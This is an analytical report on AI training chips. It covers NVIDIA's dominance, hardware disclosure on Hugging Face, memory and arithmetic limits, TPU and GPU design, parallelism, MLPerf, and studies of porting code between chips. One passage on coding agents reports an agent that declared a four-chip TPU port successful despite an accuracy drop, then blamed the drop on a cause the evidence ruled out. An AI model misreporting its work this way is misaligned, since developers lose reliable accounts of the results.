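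NVIDIA's share has changed little. It peaked at 94% in 2023, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025), and was 91% in 2024. Based on the count up to June 1, the *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 44,715 mentions of NVIDIA chips out of 49,339 for all of 2026, again about 91%.

The papers show that researchers rely on one chip family, NVIDIA's, and spread their work over many of its designs, old and new. A shared software stack makes this easier. The A100 accounts for about 31% of all mentions projected for 2026, the H100 and H200 together for 20%, and the RTX 4090, a card sold for video games, for 13%. NVIDIA's total also includes the K80, released in 2014, and the Jetson, a small computer that researchers often put in robots.

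The index has serious limits as evidence about frontier training. It counts a paper on running a finished model as much as one on training a model. It also gives a paper by a student with one gaming card the same weight as one by a company with 10,000 H100s, which makes it a poor measure of shares of chips sold. The companies that train the largest models publish less of their work than they used to, and researchers who use a model through a cloud service often don't know or don't mention which chips it runs on.

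The index can be a poor guide to the largest training runs, although Air Street Press regards chip use in papers as an early sign of wider use in industry. TPUs appeared in only 3–4% of the papers in 2024, but developers had trained 19 of the 41 frontier models studied by Cottier and colleagues on them. Google's chips are common in a small number of very large training runs but rare in ordinary research.

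The index is also unreliable for NVIDIA's smaller competitors. In June 2025, Air Street Press expected mentions of AMD's chips to nearly double that year from 264, but the final count was 251. The 2026 edition again projects a near doubling, to 472, and this forecast deserves similar caution. The projections for NVIDIA have been much closer, and the one for 2025 was only about 4% too low. Almost all the papers that use startups' chips have an author from the startup itself, so they are weak evidence that anyone else has adopted those chips.

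### Signs of training hardware on Hugging Face

Ríos and colleagues counted models instead of papers in their audit of Hugging Face. They found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 popular models and no sign of any training chip for more than 40%. How much we can conclude from these numbers depends on how they classified the models.

Their program searched each model's documentation and code for terms associated with 14 chip providers, seven Western and seven Chinese. It treated some terms as strong evidence, including "CUDA" for NVIDIA, "ROCm" (a software platform) for AMD, "Trainium" for Amazon and "Ascend" for Huawei. Strong evidence could be enough to identify the provider. When the program found only weaker evidence, it used a language model to decide.

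This method favors NVIDIA in two ways besides counting code that merely runs on NVIDIA's GPUs. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI research, also uses the name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs, so code for a model trained on AMD chips can look like NVIDIA code. The program could also stop searching once it found a strong signal, so it may have missed a second kind of chip in models trained on more than one.

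The program also treated NVIDIA product names, such as A100 and H100, as weaker evidence than a mention of CUDA. The opposite order would make more sense for finding out what a developer trained on. A developer who writes that a model took two weeks to train on 64 A100s is describing the training run, while a line of CUDA code may have nothing to do with it.

Other providers' counts have errors too. The search terms for Apple and Intel include tools that people mainly use to run models rather than train them, such as Apple's Core ML and Intel's OpenVINO. The program did not search for chips from Cerebras or SambaNova, although Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on its own chips.

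Even if every classification were correct, NVIDIA's share of all the models in the audit could be as low as 41%, if developers trained none of the models whose hardware is unknown on its chips, or above 80%, if they trained all of them that way. Among the models with any evidence of their hardware, NVIDIA's share was at least 68%.

Ríos and colleagues also conclude that developers' choices of training chips have diversified over the past year. They rely on press reports about particular laboratories and on Epoch AI's records, because their audit describes the site only in early May 2026 and can't show change over time. Epoch AI's records include models trained on a mixture of chips. Amazon, for example, trained its Nova Pro model on both its own Trainium chips and NVIDIA's. These cases show that alternatives exist at large companies, but not how common they are.

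Developers disclose training hardware even less often for closed models, which they do not release for download. Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed notable models. They expect that developers themselves disclosed the hardware for an even smaller share, because Epoch AI fills in some entries from other evidence.

The missing models may also differ from the known ones. Among prominent laboratories, only Zhipu AI had documented its own training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports say DeepSeek has also trained on them, but its model descriptions and technical reports do not mention this. If developers who adopt other chips are less open about their hardware than those who stay with NVIDIA, public counts will lag behind any move away from NVIDIA.

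## What large training runs demand of a chip

Developers used the P100 for three notable models and the V100 for 68. The engineering of large training runs explains much of this difference. It also explains why NVIDIA and Google, working separately, built similar machines.

### When memory sets the pace

A chip can't finish a calculation before its circuits have done all the arithmetic, or before its memory has delivered all the data. The roofline model combines these two limits. It uses a program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the program performs per byte it moves. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, state the model as follows:

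attainable speed = peak FLOP/s or memory speed × arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower

A chip's attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays there. The V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a memory speed of 900 billion bytes per second, can reach its peak at 139 operations per byte.

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 512 rows of data at once. In a language model, each row would be a token. The chip multiplies a 512 × 1,024 matrix of data by a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix of parameters, using two bytes for each number:

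- Operations: 2 × 512 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 4.29 billion
- Bytes read and written: 2 × (512 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 4,096 + 512 × 4,096) ≈ 13.6 million
- Arithmetic intensity: 4.29 billion ÷ 13.6 million ≈ 315 operations per byte

Since 315 is more than 139, arithmetic limits the layer's speed on a V100. The table shows what happens when the layer processes fewer tokens at once.

| Tokens at once | Operations per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Highest possible share of peak speed |
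|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 µs | 9.3 µs | 0.7% |
| 32 | 31 | 2.1 µs | 9.7 µs | 22% |
| 128 | 111 | 8.6 µs | 10.8 µs | 80% |
| 512 | 315 | 34.4 µs | 15.1 µs | 100% |

The memory time hardly changes between 1 and 128 tokens because most of the traffic is parameters, and the chip has to read all 4.2 million of them even for a single token. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that training sends thousands of tokens through the same parameters together, while a finished model writes its answer one token at a time. Training can therefore make good use of a chip whose arithmetic is fast relative to its memory. When the same chip writes an answer for a single user, its arithmetic units are idle much of the time because data arrives from memory too slowly.

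### What the V100 added

The P100 already had high-bandwidth memory and NVLink, and the V100 had faster versions of both. The V100's main new feature was the tensor core, NVIDIA's matrix unit. In one clock cycle, each tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions (NVIDIA, 2017). The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second, so its peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion operations per second.

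The P100 figures in this table come from NVIDIA's data sheet for that chip.

| | P100 | V100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 32-bit speed | 10.6 trillion FLOP/s | 15.7 trillion FLOP/s | 1.5× |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 21.2 trillion FLOP/s | 125 trillion FLOP/s | 5.9× |
| HBM capacity at release | 16 GB | 16 GB | None |
| HBM speed | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.2× |
| NVLink speed | 160 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 1.9× |

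NVIDIA advertised a 12-fold increase for training, based on comparing the V100's tensor cores with the P100's 32-bit speed. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018), a talk by an NVIDIA engineer, includes a table with the same comparison. The comparison made some sense because developers usually trained in 32-bit numbers at the time, but they could get most of the increase only by switching to 16-bit numbers. In NVIDIA's tests, the V100 multiplied matrices up to 1.8 times as fast as the P100 when both used 32-bit numbers, and over nine times as fast when the V100 used its tensor cores.

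The V100 was also harder to keep busy, because arithmetic speed grew much more than memory speed. The P100 needed 29 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, and the V100 needed 139. For the layer in the example, processing 32 tokens at once would be enough for the P100 to reach its peak but would leave the V100 at 22% of its own.

### Training in 16-bit numbers

The V100's 16-bit format, FP16, uses five bits for a number's size and ten for its digits, which causes two problems in training. First, many of the gradients, which the program uses to adjust each parameter, are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. Second, a small adjustment can disappear when the chip adds it to a much larger parameter. FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0004 to a parameter of 1 gives 1, however many times the program repeats the step.

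Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, a paper from Baidu and NVIDIA, combined three remedies:

- **A 32-bit master copy.** The program does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit copies of the parameters but adds the adjustments to a 32-bit original.
- **Loss scaling.** The program multiplies the loss, the number that measures the model's error, by a constant such as 8. This makes every gradient eight times larger, so fewer of them round to zero. The program divides by 8 again before it adjusts the parameters.
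- **32-bit sums.** The chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits, which tensor cores can do directly.

Some models failed without these remedies. A Mandarin speech recognizer lost 80% of its accuracy, relative to 32-bit training, when the researchers removed the master copy. An object detector did not train without loss scaling, but with a scaling factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in 32-bit training. Six image classifiers needed no loss scaling and matched their 32-bit accuracy almost exactly. The speech models had up to 215 million parameters, about an 800th of GPT-3's 175 billion, so the researchers could not tell from these tests whether the method would work at that larger size.

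Developers still use these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of loss scaling in which the program adjusts the factor automatically. It starts with a large factor, such as 32,768. If a gradient becomes too large for FP16, the program skips that weight update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

### Google's training chips

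Google started work on the TPU v2 in 2014 and put it into service in 2017. Like a tensor core, its matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits. Its 128 × 128 grid of multipliers, called a systolic array, is much larger than a tensor core.

A larger grid of multipliers saves memory traffic, because doubling its sides quadruples the number of multipliers but only doubles the data entering along the edges. But part of a large grid is idle when the matrices are smaller than the grid. In Google's simulations of image networks, a single 256 × 256 grid achieved 22–30% utilization, compared with 37–48% for four 128 × 128 grids with the same total number of multipliers. The first TPU had a 256 × 256 grid, and Google chose the smaller size for the TPU v2.

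Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16 or BF16, uses eight bits for a number's size and seven for its digits. It covers the same range as the usual 32-bit format, so developers don't need loss scaling. Its multipliers are also about half the size of those for FP16, the other common 16-bit format, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. But bfloat16 rounds more coarsely, with neighboring numbers just above 1 spaced 0.008 apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping a 32-bit master copy with bfloat16 too, especially for long runs with small adjustments. NVIDIA later adopted bfloat16 and supports it on the A100.

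Google built these chips into pods with their own network. TPU v2 pods had up to 256 chips, v3 pods up to 1,024 and v4 pods up to 4,096. The v2 and v3 pods used a two-dimensional torus, a flat grid whose opposite edges connect. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the three-dimensional torus used in v4 pods, which has more links between distant parts of the pod. A cut through the middle of a 64 × 64 torus crosses 128 links, while a cut through a 16 × 16 × 16 torus with the same number of chips crosses 512. Optical switches, which steer light with tiny mirrors, connect blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange the network in milliseconds. The switches and other optical parts account for less than 5% of the system's cost.

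### GPT-3 on V100s and P100s

GPT-3 shows how much difference the V100 made to a large run. At 30% utilization, 1,000 V100s would need about 97 days to train it. For 1,000 P100s at the same utilization, the training-compute formula gives:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 21.2 trillion × 0.3) ≈ 49 million seconds, or about 570 days

If OpenAI had trained with 32-bit numbers on the P100s, the run would have taken over three years. Developers rarely want to wait even 570 days, since better chips and methods are likely to appear in the meantime.

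Assuming the same utilization for both chips probably exaggerates the gap. The P100 does less arithmetic for each byte it can move through memory or over the network, so it would have been easier to keep busy. OpenAI could also have finished in 97 days with about 5,900 P100s, but it would have had to divide the work among nearly six times as many chips.

### Dividing the work among chips

Even 1,000 V100s have to exchange a great deal of data. GPT-3's parameters alone take 350 GB in 16-bit numbers, 22 times the memory of an early V100. Training needs several times more space for gradients and other data. Developers therefore have to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, each of which depends on the network differently.

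In data parallelism, each copy of GPT-3 would have to combine 350 GB of 16-bit gradients with those of the other copies at every step. The traffic is heavy but regular, and chips can send some of it while they are still calculating.

Tensor parallelism needs the network during each matrix multiplication. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with two chips that can each perform 197 trillion operations per second and send the other 45 billion bytes per second. Each chip handles half of a layer's inputs, and then the two exchange and add their partial results. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the layer has more than about 8,755 inputs. Processing more tokens at once does not change this threshold, because it increases the arithmetic and the data exchanged by the same factor.

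Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would not make a layer with 8,000 inputs run faster, because exchanging data between chips already takes longer than the arithmetic. Google's TPU v6e has about twice the peak speed of the v5p. According to *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to Google's open-source training software MaxText, the v6e must perform 5,100 operations for each byte sent along one dimension of its network to stay busy, compared with 2,550 for the v5p.

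Pipeline parallelism sends less data but leaves chips idle some of the time. Suppose 16 groups of chips process a batch in 48 equal pieces, with each group taking one unit of time per piece. The last group waits 15 units for its first piece, and the first group is idle for 15 units after finishing its last. Each group is therefore idle for 15 of the 63 units, or 24% of the time. Smaller pieces reduce the waiting but require more frequent messages and make each matrix multiplication smaller.

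How well developers fit these methods to the network can matter as much as a new chip. Jouppi and colleagues report that on 512 TPU v4 chips, changing the shape of the network and the division of the work made a language model train 2.3 times as fast as it had with a novice's settings. For GPT-3, their settings were 1.2 times as fast as an expert's.

Some training systems can do without a network like Google's. Google simulated TPU v4 chips linked directly only in groups of eight, with the groups connected by InfiniBand, a network that many data centers use. Combining gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but Google estimated that training as a whole might slow by as little as 10%. Meta used a similar arrangement of fast and slower links to train Llama 3.1 405B.

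### Why a fast chip can be unfit for a large run

A chip with a high peak speed can still be a poor choice for a run on 10,000 chips, and one possible reason is too little memory. The Colossus Mk2, from the British company Graphcore, had 900 MB of very fast memory on the processor itself but no HBM. Holding GPT-3's parameters in that memory would take about 390 chips, and training has to store other data too. The Mk2's peak speed was only about 10% below the TPU v4's, but Jouppi and colleagues found that a later version of the Mk2 took over four times as long as the TPU v4 on two standard tests with 256 chips.

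A single failed chip can also stop a whole run. A TPU v4 pod has 1,024 host computers, each controlling four chips, and Google designed the pod for hosts that are unavailable 0.1% to 1% of the time. If hosts fail independently, all 1,024 are available at once 36% of the time at the lower rate and about 0.003% of the time at the higher one. A run on 10,000 chips would need 2,500 such hosts, which would all be available only 8% of the time even at the lower rate.

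Google's optical switches reduce this problem by connecting spare blocks of chips in place of broken ones. Developers also save the state of a run regularly so they can restart it after a failure. Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days amount to roughly one for every six years of running a single H100. Someone testing a few chips for a month would probably see no failures, but at the same rate a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours.

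Numerical errors can also spread from one chip to the rest. If a gradient becomes too large for its format, the chip records it as infinite, and combining it with the other chips' gradients makes the total infinite too. Unless the software detects this and skips the update, the affected parameters are ruined in every copy of the model. Smaller rounding errors may be harder to catch, because they can build up over a long run without showing in a short test. A new chip therefore has to be tested in long runs on many chips, and few developers want to risk an expensive model on the first attempt.

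### How the transformer and matrix hardware came to fit

The leading language models before the transformer were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and need the result for each word before they can process the next. If such a network is trained on 32 texts of 512 words each, it can process only 32 words at once, one from each text. In the example layer, that would limit a V100 to 22% of its peak speed. A transformer can process all 16,384 words at once in training, which is far more than the V100 needs.

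The example is somewhat unfair to recurrent networks, because a chip can sometimes keep their parameters in memory on the processor instead of reading them again at each step. Extra memory of this kind on the TPU v4 doubled the speed of one of Google's recurrent models. Even so, transformers rose from 21% of Google's TPU work in April 2019 to 57% of its TPU v4 training in October 2022, while recurrent networks fell from 21% to 2%. The 2019 figures also include running finished models, so they are not fully comparable with those from 2022.

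The fit between transformers and these chips was partly luck. Google had started designing the TPU v2 about three years before its researchers published the transformer, and NVIDIA announced the V100 shortly before the paper came out. Both companies designed the chips for neural networks in general. The transformer did well partly because it used the chips' matrix units so fully, an effect that some researchers call the hardware lottery.

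Since then, chip designers and model developers have adapted to each other. NVIDIA gave the H100 a "Transformer Engine" for 8-bit arithmetic, and developers often choose layer sizes to suit the chips and how they will divide the work. They also write code for particular chips. FlashAttention, for example, computes the transformer's attention step with less memory traffic. Patel and Singh report that its second version reached 50–73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100, and that a third version uses the H100's new features. Such work gives developers a reason to stay with a chip they already know, even when the same company makes its successor.

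### What this explains about the range of chips

Engineering requirements suggest that most chips for large training runs should have matrix units, 16-bit arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and fast links. The table compares several companies' chips by the number of operations per byte they need to reach their peak 16-bit speed. The calculation uses specifications collected by Patel and Singh and by Jouppi and colleagues.

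| Chip | Designer | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | NVIDIA | 153 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 229 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 230 |
| MI300X | AMD | 247 |
| B200 | NVIDIA | 281 |
| H100 | NVIDIA | 295 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 313 |
| Gaudi 3 | Intel | 496 |
| LPU | Groq | 2 |

Most of the training chips in the table need between about 150 and 310 operations per byte, although four companies designed them. Intel's Gaudi 3 and Google's TPU v6e, which needs about 570, are exceptions. Groq designed its LPU to run finished models quickly, so the chip has very fast memory on the processor and relatively little capacity for arithmetic.

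Many other AI chips were never candidates for frontier training, so developers of frontier models have fewer options than the market offers. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 120 commercial products from about 50 companies. Many of these are for cameras, cars or speech recognition, and some can run trained models but not train them.

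Matrix units beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suit large training runs well, but they are not the only possible design. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the wafer and no HBM. It can train large models by keeping the parameters in a separate memory system.

Peak speeds also help explain why the V100 stayed in use longer than the P100. The V100 came out only a year after the P100 and was nearly six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 came three years later and was 2.5 times as fast as the V100, so developers had less reason to replace their chips quickly. They still used the V100 for ten notable models published in 2023, when the H100 was about eight times as fast. Speed alone can't explain this, but for smaller models, developers may have used the chips they already had.

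These requirements limit the kinds of machine that can train a frontier model, but they don't explain why developers have relied on so few chip designers. The physical requirements are public, and several companies have chips whose published specifications meet them. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak 16-bit speed than the H100, faster memory and more than twice as much of it. The need for proven reliability gives some advantage to companies whose chips have already completed large runs, but Google and NVIDIA also started without such a record.

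## Tests of moving training from one chip to another

Several companies sell chips with the specifications for large training runs, but a developer can use one only if their training code runs on it correctly and fast enough. Researchers have measured the difficulty of porting, or moving code to another chip, by running the same operations on two chips, by training whole models on a less familiar chip and, recently, by having AI agents port the code.

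### Porting between GPUs and TPUs in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues ran individual functions from the programming frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and Google's TPU v3. TensorFlow and JAX also come from Google. A function is one ready-made operation, such as sorting a list of numbers.

The researchers took each framework's 20 most common functions in public code and 50 random ones from across the range of popularity. After they removed duplicates and functions without a usable test, 63 to 65 remained per framework. They ran each function's official tests on both chips. A function failed completely if it didn't run at all, and partly if only some of its tests ran.

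| Framework | Functions tested | Failed partly or completely on the GPU | Failed partly or completely on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 63 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 65 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 63 | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions failed at least as often as obscure ones. Of PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Failure rates on the newer A100 were within about two percentage points of those on the T4.

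Of 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 35 (81.4%) took over ten times as long on the TPU. The largest slowdown was in a sorting function, whose running time rose from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds.

A whole training run would probably have slowed down much less. PyTorch reached the TPU through PyTorch/XLA, an adapter that collected operations and compiled them into TPU instructions before running them. Compiling a small operation can take far longer than running it, and may account for much of the 948 milliseconds. A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times but needs to compile it only once.

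JAX functions had few problems on either chip, and 56 of the 61 that ran on both were faster on the TPU. In 2023, a developer who wrote in JAX could therefore move between GPUs and TPUs fairly easily, but moving was hard for the much larger number of researchers who had written their code in PyTorch.

### Advertised and measured speed on AMD's MI300X

PyTorch handles AMD's GPUs much like NVIDIA's, so most code runs on them, but it may run well below the speed that AMD advertises. In late 2024, SemiAnalysis timed 16-bit matrix multiplications on AMD's MI300X and measured about 620 trillion operations per second, or 47% of the chip's peak of 1,307 trillion. NVIDIA's H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73% of its peak of 989 trillion. The MI300X was therefore about 14% slower than the H100 in this test, although its peak speed is 32% higher.

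*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons for such gaps. AMD has two libraries for multiplying matrices, each with many algorithms, and the fastest choice depends on the shapes of the matrices. The researchers tried the options for the shapes in their model and stored the fastest in a lookup table. They also found that the MI300X needs about 200 billion operations in a single matrix multiplication to reach its best speed. The example layer in the previous section requires about 4 billion for 512 tokens.

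Most training software is also written for servers whose chips are connected the way NVIDIA connects them. NVIDIA's switches let two H100s exchange data as fast as eight can. AMD links each pair of MI300Xs directly at 64 GB per second. Each chip has seven of these links and reaches their combined speed of 448 GB per second only when all eight chips take part. A program that splits its work between pairs of chips would get one-seventh of that speed. The researchers therefore advise dividing work either among all eight chips or not at all.

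A test that runs an ordinary program generally measures the chip and its software together. Anthony and colleagues point out that such tests favor the established supplier, because most programmers have already optimized their code for its chips.

### ZAYA1

The same paper, from November 2025, reports on ZAYA1, a language model that the AI company Zyphra trained on MI300Xs with help from IBM and AMD. The network cards also came from AMD, though the servers had Intel CPUs. ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 760 million out of 8.3 billion. Zyphra reports that it performs about as well as the open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

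Zyphra trained ZAYA1 on 12 trillion tokens in the two main phases, nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But it needed far less computation, because so few parameters are active:

6 × 760 million × 12 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 1/6 of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 1/700 of that used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Later phases added about 2 trillion tokens, which doesn't change the comparison much.

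The model's small size also made the run easier to organize. Each MI300X has 192 GB of memory, enough for a complete copy of the parameters, so Zyphra used only data parallelism in the main phases. A frontier model would also need tensor parallelism, which relies on the links within a server. Those links are where AMD's design differs most from NVIDIA's.

Zyphra still had to do a lot of engineering. It modified Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software, and wrote some of its own kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. It also chose the sizes of the model's layers to suit the MI300X. ZAYA1 is good evidence that a skilled team can train a competitive small model on AMD's chips, but weak evidence about a run hundreds of times larger.

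### What MLPerf compares

MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest, which leaves a variation of roughly 5% for most tests. They may also rewrite the software for their own chips. The results therefore show how fast a system can train a model after experts have tuned it, rather than how fast an outsider's code would run on it.

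Only Google, Intel and NVIDIA entered the first round, in December 2018. The v6.0 round, in June 2026, had 24 organizations, 95 systems and 13 accelerators (Digital Applied, 2026). The chips were less varied than these numbers suggest, because many of the organizations build servers or rent out computing power using other companies' chips. Newcomers that June included the server maker Inventec and the cloud company Vultr.

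The next round, v6.1, came out in November 2026. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the largest entry for each of six chips, which come from three designers.

| Chip | Designer | Chips in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | NVIDIA | 10,240 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 8,192 |
| Rubin | NVIDIA | 1,024 |
| MI355X | AMD | 128 |
| MI350X | AMD | 32 |
| MI300X | AMD | 8 |

Only NVIDIA and Google showed systems anywhere near the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Hardwareluxx attributes AMD's small entries partly to its current chips' lack of rack-scale links, which AMD plans to add in the next generation. But more than 128 AMD chips can work together, as in Zyphra's cluster, which connects MI300Xs in groups of 240.

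Chips are hard to compare directly because submitters choose different tests and numbers of chips. Hardwareluxx found only one clean comparison of three chips, which used eight of each. In that test, AMD's MI355X was about 20% faster than its MI350X, and both were well ahead of NVIDIA's H200 NVL. The H200 is older, so the result doesn't show how AMD's chips compare with NVIDIA's best.

Comparisons over time are difficult too. MLCommons replaced two tests in November 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025). It added two more in v6.0, including one using DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is now the largest model in the suite (MLCommons, 2026). Software also changes between rounds. In v6.1, AMD's results improved by about 20% on the same hardware and NVIDIA's by 20–85%, depending on the model. A competitor that catches up with the software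 for last year's NVIDIA chips may still be behind, because NVIDIA keeps improving that software.

### Who stays out of MLPerf

Companies enter MLPerf voluntarily and can skip any test they expect to do badly on. NVIDIA says its platform was the only one with results on every test in v6.0, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) says the same of v6.1. This shows how broad NVIDIA's software support is, but not that other chips would have lost the tests they missed, since a company may also stay out to save its engineers' time or because it has nothing to gain from publicity.

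None of Amazon's chips appear in Hardwareluxx's table, although AWS, Amazon's cloud division, quotes Anthropic as saying it trains and serves Claude on almost a million Trainium2 chips. Huawei's chips are also missing. A count of MLPerf entries would therefore leave out two of the four companies whose chips have recently trained some of the largest models.

Google, whose cloud rents out both TPUs and GPUs, published ten results in v6.1, some on its own TPUs and some on NVIDIA's GB300.

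Even the largest MLPerf tests are very short. In one of Google's entries, 8,192 TPUs reached the target in 1.70 minutes. A run that short would rarely reveal the kind of failures that kept interrupting Meta's Llama run, so a system could do well in MLPerf and still be too unreliable to train a frontier model.

### Coding agents that port or write code

Porting is mostly writing, testing and debugging code, which AI agents can now do for many kinds of software. Three studies from 2026 tested AI models on parts of this work: *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção), *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues) and *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues).

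| Study | Task | AI models | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Port ten small PyTorch projects from NVIDIA GPUs to TPUs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | $2–$23 in model fees per project |
| Zang and colleagues | Write kernels for 110 operations on each of six chips | Claude Opus 4.6 and three others | 83–96% for Opus 4.6 as an agent | About $20,000 in model fees for the whole study |
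| Liu and colleagues | Write AMD kernels for 200 PyTorch tasks | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5–24% | One attempt per task |

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing what a developer would want from an agent. They randomly chose ten research projects from a screened list, all small enough to run on a single chip with 16 GB of memory. Most of the projects adapted an existing language model to a new task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ported each project and compared its results with those of the original code on an NVIDIA L4 GPU.

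Eight ports preserved the project's main result, although three of them matched a GPU run that had fallen short of the published paper. The median port took under two hours of the agent's time. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, and the model fees don't include their time or the cost of the test runs.

Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was PyTorch/XLA repeatedly recompiling the program, which could make a training step tens of times slower. For the nine ports that finished, a full run on the TPU cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the GPU, and only five were cheaper on the TPU.

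In a separate experiment, the agent moved one project to four TPU chips and reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. The likely cause was a change in gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set limit. The original code computed one gradient for all 32 examples in a step and then clipped it. On four chips, each chip clipped the gradient for its own eight examples before the chips averaged their gradients.

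Clipping gradients before averaging them can give a different result from clipping the average. Suppose the limit is 1 and four chips compute gradients of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, which needs no clipping. If each chip clips its gradient first, the gradients become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5.

On a single TPU chip, the same project reached 86.54%, almost exactly the GPU's result. When the researchers asked the agent to explain the loss of accuracy on four chips, it attributed the loss to the TPU's number format, which the single-chip run rules out. Comparing the four-chip run with the GPU run early on would probably have caught the problem, because accuracy after 500 steps was 54.3% on the four chips and 73.1% on the GPU. The agent had to make such comparisons in the ten main ports, but not in this experiment. A frontier run divides its work among thousands of chips, and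 a developer can't first complete it on a GPU as a check, so an error like this could be very expensive.

### Kernels for less familiar chips

Zang and colleagues tested the narrower skill of writing kernels in Triton, a language that works on several companies' chips. They used NVIDIA's A100, chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two chips whose makers they don't name. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 92% of the operations on NVIDIA's chip and 83–96% on the others.

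Correct kernels could still be slow. On NVIDIA's chip, they ran at 86% of the speed of the existing code on average, and on one of the unnamed chips at 18%. Writing kernels for the five other chips also took 27–106% more tokens and 67–100% more time than for NVIDIA's. Weaker combinations of model and agent sometimes failed badly on unfamiliar hardware. One that used the Chinese model GLM-5.0 scored 87% on NVIDIA's chip and 25% on Iluvatar's.

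The success rates in Liu and colleagues' study are much lower, but they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The researchers, who work at AMD, asked models from 2025 to write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and gave each model a single attempt without any error messages. In Zang and colleagues' study, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 39% of the operations on NVIDIA's chip in one attempt, and on 92% when it could run and correct its code as an agent.

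Liu and colleagues also found that training a model on more AMD code helps. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tens of thousands of kernels they had tested on AMD's chips. Its success rate rose from 14.5% to 34%, higher than those of all three larger models. AMD can therefore reduce NVIDIA's advantage by publishing code for models to learn from, as it did with this collection.

Opus 4.6 is several versions older than the Opus 5.5 that Sun and colleagues used, and newer models would probably do better on both kernel tests. None of the three studies ported the training code of a frontier model.

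### New PyTorch software for TPUs and Trainium

Chip designers are also making porting easier. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU to replace an older adapter, PyTorch/XLA. Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchTPU* that the older adapter compiled slowly, required changes throughout a developer's code and lacked PyTorch's usual way of running one operation at a time. With TorchTPU, a simple program may need little change beyond replacing "cuda" with "tpu".

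Google reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run on TPUs with TorchTPU. This is a large improvement on 2023, when 44% of the PyTorch functions in Mince and colleagues' sample failed on TPUs. But a model that runs on a TPU may still run slowly. Basile and colleagues warn that a model designed for GPUs may have layers of the wrong shape for a TPU's large matrix units.

Training on many chips with TorchTPU can also be slow by default. TPU programs that exchange data must be identical on every chip, or they may stall or corrupt memory, and PyTorch doesn't guarantee that they are identical. TorchTPU therefore compiles each exchange separately, so the chips can't calculate while they exchange data. This can reduce a run's speed by 30–40%. Developers can avoid the slowdown if they know their code is the same on every chip, and Google is working on a general solution.

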